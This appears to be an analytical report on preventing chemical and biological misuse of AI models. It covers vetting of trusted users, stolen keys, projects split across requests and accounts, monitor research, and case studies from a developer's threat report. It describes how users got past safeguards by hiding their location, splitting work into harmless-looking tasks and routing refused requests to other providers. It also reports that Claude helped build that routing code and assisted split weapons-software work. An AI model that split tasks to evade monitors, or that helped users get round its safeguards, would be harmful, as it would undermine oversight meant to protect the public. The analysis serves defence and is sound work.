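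OpenAI requires applicants for GPT-Rosalind to pass a government ID check. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, their institution must also withdraw a person's access promptly when it should end. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company reserved the model for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme for vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

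Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that it was making models and agents available to trusted partners who work on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, researchers and biosecurity organisations. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* says that trusted researchers get the latest models to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures. The company lists monitoring as one of four steps in its safety process, but it does not appear to have published rules on admission and removal as specific as OpenAI's.

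Nearly all of this is for biologists. An industrial chemist might qualify for one of Anthropic's exemptions, which depend on business need, but would have no biology project to describe on OpenAI's form. Suppliers of restricted substances already check their customers' trade and intended use, and national authorities know which sites have declared scheduled chemicals. An AI developer could accept confirmation from either as evidence, but none of the programmes described here mentions doing so.

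### Four projects whose purpose stayed unclear

An identity check is least useful against someone whose identity and profession are real. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes several such people. One of its five biology cases concerns a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the other four (cases 2 to 5) concern particular research projects.

| Case | What Anthropic saw | Why the purpose stayed unclear | Did the classifiers block it? |
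|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A researcher with a credible institutional background planned bird flu experiments over several weeks and thousands of messages | The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, or help someone create one | Yes, on stronger models; the researcher used weaker ones |
| 3 | A reseller's customer drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the findings could serve the opposite aim | No |
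| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | The stated aim was new medicines, but the software could also design harmful molecules | Largely not |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme redesigned toxins by computer and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports | The researcher described most of the work as medical | Largely not |

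In the bird flu case, the researcher connected from a country that Anthropic does not serve, through a rented server in the United States, and used a privacy-focused email service. The classifiers on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and, later, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and ideas for the study.

The researcher's hiding their location reveals little about their purpose. Anthropic refuses service to whole countries, so any scientist in one of them has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1. The vague progress reports in case 5 are somewhat stronger evidence because the researcher was hiding the subject itself, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential for ordinary reasons.

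The classifiers let most of the toxin work through by design. Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained scientists studying new compounds, and their stated aim was medicine. In case 3, the classifiers did not block the request because it focused on weakening the virus.

Anthropic banned the accounts it investigated and used the findings to adjust its safeguards. In the two toxin cases, it gave the users' location as the reason for the bans. It therefore did not have to decide what the research was for, but the same projects might well have continued if the researchers had been in a permitted country.

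All of this is Anthropic's own account. It withheld the countries, institutions and specific biological agents, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the conversations or its estimates of how much Claude helped. A Reuters article in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, mentions that the findings met some scepticism. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases are reasonable evidence that scientists use Claude covertly for dual-use work, but weak evidence that anyone used it for a weapon.

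Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support its claim that a classifier alone cannot separate good uses of these capabilities from bad ones, but they give less support to the idea that vetting can. A check on these users would probably have confirmed that they were scientists with real research programmes. It would also have shown which institution employed them and who paid for the work, and Anthropic would then have had to decide on that basis whether to give them access.

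### Sincere scientists in state programmes

The Soviet programme Biopreparat shows that scientists can be sincere about the purpose of their work and still be wrong. It employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and according to Anthropic, most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A researcher who had not yet been told would pass an identity check, hold genuine certificates and honestly describe the work as they understood it.

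A developer can vet the institution as well as the scientist by asking who funds a laboratory, whether it has military ties and whether outsiders can inspect it. This is probably the best available approach, but it judges people by their employer. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in one 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries, and most were ordinary civilian science. Banning those institutions would stop a few worrying projects along with many harmless ones.

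Checking who is asking also favours friendly governments. Anthropic offers cleared American officials a model without classifiers, while it bans civilian scientists for connecting from excluded countries. The company can argue that it knows more about American vetting and has some recourse if things go wrong. A scientist in an excluded country could still fairly object that the rule depends more on location than on purpose.

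### Stolen credentials and insiders

Anthropic's February risk report considers whether an attacker could exploit an exemption by getting approved as a trusted customer or by stealing an approved customer's API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to Anthropic. The company calls this unlikely but not implausible, and expects the problem to need more attention as it grants more exemptions.

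If each of 10,000 exempt accounts had a one-in-10,000 chance of being stolen each year, Anthropic could expect about one theft a year. Most thieves would want free computing or something to sell, but a buyer might want help making a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's defences include security requirements for trusted customers, monitoring of how they use the models, and contractors who search criminal markets for leaked keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

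Cheap identity checks are easier to defeat. In its September report, Anthropic describes networks that opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards so that other companies could copy its models' abilities. A $2 check would be a minor expense for such a well-organised group. It might still discourage a lone novice, who would have to commit fraud before asking the first question and might leave a trail.

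Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real and a background check covers only past conduct. OpenAI makes the employer share responsibility, which is sensible because a laboratory manager is more likely than an AI company to notice a colleague behaving strangely. This works only if the employer takes the duty seriously, and it offers no protection if the employer is behind the project. Monitoring by the developer provides a second check because it can detect when an approved vaccine researcher suddenly asks about a toxin unrelated to the purpose stated on the application.

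### Who gets left out

A large drug company can easily name a safety officer, document its access reviews and have a lawyer sign the terms. A two-person start-up or an independent researcher may work just as carefully but be unable to meet those conditions. Access can also depend on location. Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research* reports that the first preview, in April 2026, was open only to qualified customers in the United States.

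Cost is the easiest barrier to remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays for access for members of its biodefence programme. In October 2026, OpenAI also introduced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, as described in its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. These schemes help institutions that can pass the vetting but cannot afford the model. They do not help researchers at ineligible institutions.

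Certificates raise a similar difficulty because not every country issues them. Wybitul accepts that his system could therefore exclude legitimate researchers. He proposes that developers work with regional authorities to find equivalents and let people apply for manual approval in the meantime. Manual approval is fairer but slow, and it depends on reviewers being able to assess laboratories in countries they may know little about. If developers published their approval rates by country and type of institution, outsiders could at least see who was rejected most often.

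### What verification reveals about users

Once a developer has checked a scientist's identity, it can link a real name to every question that scientist asks. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A record of who is studying which pathogen would interest a foreign intelligence service, and a drug company's questions might reveal its next product to a competitor.

In discussing case 5, Anthropic observes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets in their conversations, and that this information can help governments prepare for threats. That is a benefit if the research is a weapons programme. But a legitimate laboratory may be less comfortable with a supplier that reads its conversations for secrets, particularly since Anthropic also plans to run its own drug programmes, according to Reuters.

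Developers can reduce the exposure. Wybitul recommends tools such as Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores customers' data on cloud infrastructure that the customers control. It said that until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations.

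A developer that keeps no records cannot look back through a project for signs of misuse. Anthropic says that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention as well as checks on users and institutions. As a compromise, a developer could encrypt vetted users' records, keep them for a fixed period, and let investigators open them only after a specific alarm and with the approval of someone outside the investigating team. Users would still have to trust the company to follow these rules, so an independent auditor should be able to see how often investigators opened the records and why.

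## Projects split across requests, accounts and providers

Records of a user's requests are useful only if the developer can recognise a harmful project in them, which is difficult when each request looks harmless. Dividing a prohibited project into such requests, known as decomposition, can defeat a safeguard that examines requests one at a time, even if it judges each one correctly.

### How harmless requests can add up

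A classifier that screens requests one at a time estimates whether each answer would be dangerous by itself. Answers about precursors usually would not be, because lawful firms buy, purify, store and dispose of the same substances. But the combination of requests may still be unusual, as when one person with no evident business reason asks about everything a particular weapon requires. A system that keeps no memory between requests would miss this pattern.

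Honest people also split their work. A chemist may open a new conversation for each problem, and five colleagues developing one product may use five accounts. A developer therefore can't treat splitting alone as a sign of bad intent.

Splitting a project also makes it harder to complete. The attacker has to know what the parts are, combine the answers and notice when they don't fit together. The assistant can't warn him about conflicts between conversations it processes separately. Splitting is hardest for a novice, who needs the most help, and easiest for a trained chemist. The novice's disadvantage may shrink if another AI model can do some of the planning.

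### Why suspicion does not simply add up

Suppose a classifier gives each of 40 requests a 4% chance of belonging to a harmful project. None of them alone would justify a block. If the 40 chances were independent, the chance that at least one request belonged to such a project would be:

1 − 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 80%

This calculation is wrong for requests from one person because it treats them as independent, as if learning that the first 39 were innocent would not change the probability that the 40th is. The requests share an author, an employer and often a purpose, so they are likely to be all innocent or all harmful. If they all belong to one project and the later ones add no new evidence, the chance is still 4%.

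The same sum would flag any honest chemist who used the assistant enough, because the score would mostly reflect how many requests they sent. A chemist who sent 40 such requests a week would reach 80% by the end of the first week, and about 98% after 100 requests.

Bayes' rule gives a better way to combine the evidence. For each request, the developer estimates a ratio *r*, which is how much more often such a request comes up in harmful projects than in honest work:

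odds of a harmful project after 40 requests = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₄₀

Suppose one user in 100,000 has a harmful project. If each of a user's requests is equally common in harmful and lawful projects, the chance that the user's project is harmful stays the same however many requests they send. If each request is 1.1 times as common in harmful projects, the chance rises to about one in 2,200 after 40 requests. If each is 1.2 times as common, it rises to about one in 70 after the same number. Requests more typical of lawful work, such as questions about a customer's specification, lower the chance.

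A ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.1 makes little difference for one request but changes the result more than thirtyfold over 40. A developer could hardly estimate the ratios that precisely, because it has seen very few real weapons projects. The formula also treats every request as independent evidence, although a chemist who asks about one step of a process will often ask about the next. A practical monitor has to assess the requests together or avoid counting similar ones twice.

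### Scoring whole conversations

The simplest extension is to let the monitor read everything said so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on simulated transcripts of AI agents working for users. One set contained 582 conversations that split a harmful goal into smaller requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. Each monitor rescored the conversation as it went on and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold.

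A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the harmful conversations, compared with 78% for one that saw only the latest message. Both used thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of the harmless conversations.

The alarms were often badly timed. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the user's overall goal. The monitor that caught 96% of the harmful conversations raised a well-timed alarm in only 17% of them, and the best monitor did so in about 50%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the figures for one of the main monitor models fell by about 12 percentage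 points on average.

An early alarm is better than a late one when the knowledge is dangerous, because the developer can't take back an answer. But a reviewer who gets an alarm at the preparatory stage has little evidence to act on, and a chemist doing legitimate work may have taken the same step.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions instead of the wording of the requests did better on timing, but most of the models still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases where the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. A developer looking for weapons projects might disagree, since someone who has just been refused may try again in another conversation.

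Harmful projects are so rare that a 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking, though such a monitor might still serve as a first filter before a more careful check. The results come from a simulation in which one AI model wrote all the agents' messages and played the role of their tools. The researchers caution that good scores do not show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

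Context matters even more when an assistant operates a computer, because opening a page or copying a file reveals little on its own. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors typically detected 65% to 85% of harmful computer-use tasks, a lower rate than for ordinary malicious prompts. Summarising the whole run in stages improved detection, especially with the newer of two monitor models.

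### Linking one user's sessions

A monitor that reads whole conversations still starts over when the user opens a new one. To carry evidence forward, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a record of the harmful capabilities the assistant has helped each user acquire.

Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, the system marks each component as 1 if the assistant supplied it and 0 if it did not. It then merges the new marks with the old ones:

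inventory after *n* sessions = s₁ OR s₂ OR … OR sₙ

Here each *s* is the list of marks from one session, and OR means that a component counts as present if any session supplied it. The system flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any one attack. If an attack needed ten components and the threshold were 60%, the system would flag the user at the sixth different component. Asking 40 versions of the same question would add only one mark, so this avoids much of the unfairness of adding up suspicion.

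Isak and Dressman reject a single running risk score because it discards the content of past sessions, and nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking fragment will matter. In their experiments, a detector that compressed past sessions into a summary became less accurate when many harmless sessions diluted the evidence. They also record what the assistant supplied separately from the user's stated purpose.

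The inventory has a different weakness in precursor chemistry. Marks never disappear, so a process chemist who deals with purification, scale-up, storage and waste over several years might accumulate marks for most of the components of some weapon without doing anything wrong. Giving each mark an expiry date would help the chemist but also a patient attacker. It would be better to give little weight to components common in industry and more to the facts that connect an ordinary substance to a weapon. However, someone would have to list those facts, and the list would need protection.

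An inventory lists the components a user has and the sessions that supplied them, so a reviewer can check the reason for an alarm. A score alone gives the reviewer much less information.

Developers can also test in advance how often a cumulative score falsely flags heavy users. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a score designed to catch people copying an AI model's abilities, and tests it on 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 medical questions each. The false-alarm rate was 4.2% at a low threshold and 1.3% at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.6, none of the four heavy-user profiles triggered an alarm, but for the most demanding profile, resembling a student cramming for an exam, the 95th-percentile score was 0.57, just below the threshold. Real chemists vary more than simulated students, so a developer should run the same test on consenting professional users before relying on such a score.

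Tracking by user also assumes that each account belongs to one person. In one of the biology cases Anthropic described in September 2026, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. An inventory for that account would have combined the customers' projects into one that none of them was pursuing. Isak and Dressman do not address the opposite problem, in which one person uses several accounts.

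### Linking accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares requests from different users to find projects spread over several accounts. In the study, which used cybersecurity tasks, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack in a single conversation but only about 20% of those distributed over separate accounts.

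Their monitor gives each new request an ordinary suspicion score, converts the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other users. If the request is suspicious enough, or if the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests, a second AI model checks the most relevant requests together for signs that they form part of an attack. Because the second model rarely runs, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

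This monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one. The researchers improved it using findings from testers who spent two months trying to defeat it. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar versions of them across accounts.

The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. In the experiments, harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one, but on a real assistant the ratio could easily be a million to one. The results therefore provide little evidence about how many honest users such a monitor would flag in practice.

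Clustering may also suit cyberattacks better than precursor chemistry. Brown and colleagues rely on the parts of an attack sharing subtle features. Questions about different stages of a harmful chemical project may have little in common, while questions from hundreds of paint makers about the same ingredient may be almost identical. A cluster could then contain questions from an entire industry and from only one part of the harmful project.

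AI developers could limit the harm to honest users by looking for unusual activity before looking at anyone's identity. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes this approach for finding groups that act together to distort online activity. Its system first measures whether the overall pattern of activity is abnormal, without seeing account names. It then checks which accounts repeatedly took part when the pattern was abnormal, so frequent activity alone does not make an account suspicious. Applying the same rule to precursor questions would spare most users from scrutiny. But a project of a few dozen requests would barely change the totals for a widely used chemical, so this method is more likely to find a large operation than a lone attacker.

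#### When honest groups look the same

There is a mathematical limit to what any monitor can learn from the requests alone. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) derives it for groups of accounts that copy a model, but the reasoning applies more widely. Suppose an honest group whose requests are statistically identical to those of a harmful group appears in a given week with probability π. A test that detects the harmful group with probability *p* must also flag the honest group with probability *p* whenever it appears. The weekly false-alarm rate is therefore at least π × p. If the developer accepts a rate of at most α, then:

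p ≤ α ÷ π

If such an honest group appears in one week out of ten, and the developer accepts a false alarm in one week out of 1,000, the test can detect the harmful group at most 1% of the time. For a common industrial precursor, such an honest group may appear almost every week (π close to 1), because many teams work on similar problems. The test would then detect the harmful group no more often than random alarms at the permitted rate.

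The limit applies only if the two groups' requests are indistinguishable. If they differ slightly, evidence builds up over time, and the average number of weeks the best test needs is roughly:

weeks ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ D

*D* measures how much evidence an average week provides that the project is harmful. With α at one in 1,000 and *D* at 0.5, detection takes about 14 weeks. If *D* is 0.1, it takes about 69 weeks, by which time the project may be over. Better software can't remove this delay if the text doesn't show the difference between a harmful project and an honest one. A confirmed employer or a record of purchases could help, because an honest team can usually provide them.

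### Malware, weapons and purchasing on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cases of people spreading prohibited work over many requests. In one, an Iranian user developed malware for spying on people inside Iran, using free accounts in 16 single-member organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work.

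Four other cases concern software for conventional weapons, and Anthropic says the users split their work over many sessions to hide its nature. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong.

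In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that worked on software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. Linking the accounts could have helped investigators find everyone involved, but averaging a score over all nine would have made the harmful account look less suspicious.

The Moscow procurement manager's case shows the same difficulty within one account. His five lines of work ranged from sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew to a hospital contract. An automated system collected prices for about 40 items per tender. Counting these routine enquiries would have revealed far less than reading his briefings on evading trade controls.

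This supports reviewing the project as a whole instead of relying on a total. When one item raises serious concern, an investigator can retrieve the user's other work and see how it fits together. The reviews required by a duration limit could use the same records. If automated monitors reduced the candidates to 500 projects a month and each took two hours to review, the work would require six or seven full-time staff.

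The September cases seem to conflict with Anthropic's judgement in February 2026 that benign-seeming questions were unlikely to give significant uplift. Anthropic also rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, in an assessment that focused on individuals and small groups with limited resources. The users in the conventional weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. They were also asking for software, which a user can run and test immediately, whereas a chemist who receives an explanation still has to do the laboratory work.

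The September evidence therefore shows that splitting a project can weaken safeguards, but not that it gives a novice significant help with a chemical weapon. The February judgement is less reassuring about trained chemists, who are better able to divide a project and combine the answers. Anthropic's later tests of Mythos 5 also suggested that people with more expertise gained more from the model.

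### Case study 1: refused by one company, sent to another

A developer that monitored every account perfectly would still see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic's first biology case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could help vaccine developers, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

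The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated anyway and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Claude is not available. The platform's developer had designed it to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. The classifier had worked as intended, but Anthropic couldn't tell from its own records whether the researcher had obtained the answer elsewhere.

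The platform also used a service with zero data retention. A classifier could still check each message as it arrived, but nobody could search the conversations afterwards for parts of a larger project.

Instead of keeping encrypted transcripts, a developer could delete the text and keep only an inventory like the one Isak and Dressman propose. This would reveal much less about a customer's research. However, a reviewer could not check whether the system had marked a component correctly, and an innocent customer would have no transcript to challenge an alarm with.

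Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that evaded its regional blocks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developer was building the platform again through new consumer subscriptions, while its customers continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data. Claude wrote much of the revised code that sent biology requests to other models, because the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

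Claude later helped edit material about the chikungunya research. The material described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

### Other companies and open-weight models

A user may not know which company's model is answering. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. It says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. If that is right, one person's requests could reach Claude through many accounts without that person trying to hide anything, and a monitor that treated each account as a separate user would not connect them.

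Anthropic also accuses several Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It says its own research found that such copying could help a model acquire dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied conversations contained little biology. A model trained this way would not inherit Claude's safeguards.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leave even less for a developer to monitor. A user can run the model on a private computer without an account, and no company records the requests. CFG's *Beyond the binary* (a 2025 report from a European think tank) points out that the publisher can't recall the weights after release, and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Leaving hazardous knowledge out during training is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights, although its value depends on how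 well it resists tampering.

Safeguards on private models are therefore most useful for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best private ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. DeepSeek's later models narrowed the gap, but Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. The estimate is too old to measure the lag in late 2026, but it gives a sense of the time involved. Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive Anthropic's stricter safeguards, came out in May 2025. With a lag in that range, comparable open-weight models would arrive between October 2025 and March 2027, and most of that period has already passed.

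General benchmarks are also a poor guide to how far open-weight models lag behind private ones in dangerous abilities. CFG notes that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on combined benchmarks reported that July. This does not show that R1 was as helpful to someone making a weapon, because the benchmarks did not match the tests behind Anthropic's safety decision. Giving both kinds of model the same harmless laboratory problems, including failed batches to diagnose, would be a more useful way to measure the lag.

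Some users already combine both kinds of model. In one of the weapons cases, a Chinese researcher developing electronic warfare software connected it to a model running on an internal network while also using Claude. Anthropic could ban the accounts but could not switch off the other model.

### Sharing warnings between providers

If several companies each see part of a project, they may need to share information to recognise it. They already do this to some extent. A tip from OpenAI about repeated misuse on its service led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya, and Anthropic says it shares findings with other companies when an operation uses their models. The Kenyan case is evidence that a tip can start a useful investigation, but it involved social media posts rather than scientific work whose purpose was hard to judge.

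How much privacy customers lose depends on what the companies share. A payment identifier or network address from a banned account reveals relatively little about someone's work. Sharing a conversation would expose a customer's research to a second company. A warning that a named scientist has asked about a toxin could by itself damage that person's career, even if the scientist had a legitimate reason to ask.

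Sharing would also spread mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one honest chemist in 10,000 and automatically enforce one another's bans. If their mistakes are independent, about five in 10,000 would lose access to all five services. Without sharing, a chemist banned by one company could still use the other four.

Competition is also a concern, because a list of customers with unusual scientific needs would be valuable to rival AI companies. Customers and regulators could also object if the largest companies jointly decided whom to refuse. A small provider left out of the arrangement would receive no warnings and might attract users the others had banned.

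Companies could reduce these drawbacks by sharing a warning only after a person had investigated the case, and by including only technical details that help another company find the same operation. The recipient should treat the warning as a reason to check its own records, not as proof. An independent body could review how companies used the warnings and hear appeals from people who lost access. Sharing warnings this way would work better for chemical and biological weapons than for misuse in general, because a narrow subject gives companies less reason to exchange information about ordinary customers.

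Warnings between providers would still have limited benefits. Anthropic had informed other affected companies about the chikungunya platform, yet its operator returned within days. Warnings also don't stop someone from using a model they have already downloaded, and they don't help if a provider ignores them. They would be most useful against a group that needs the strongest private models for months and has to keep replacing its accounts.
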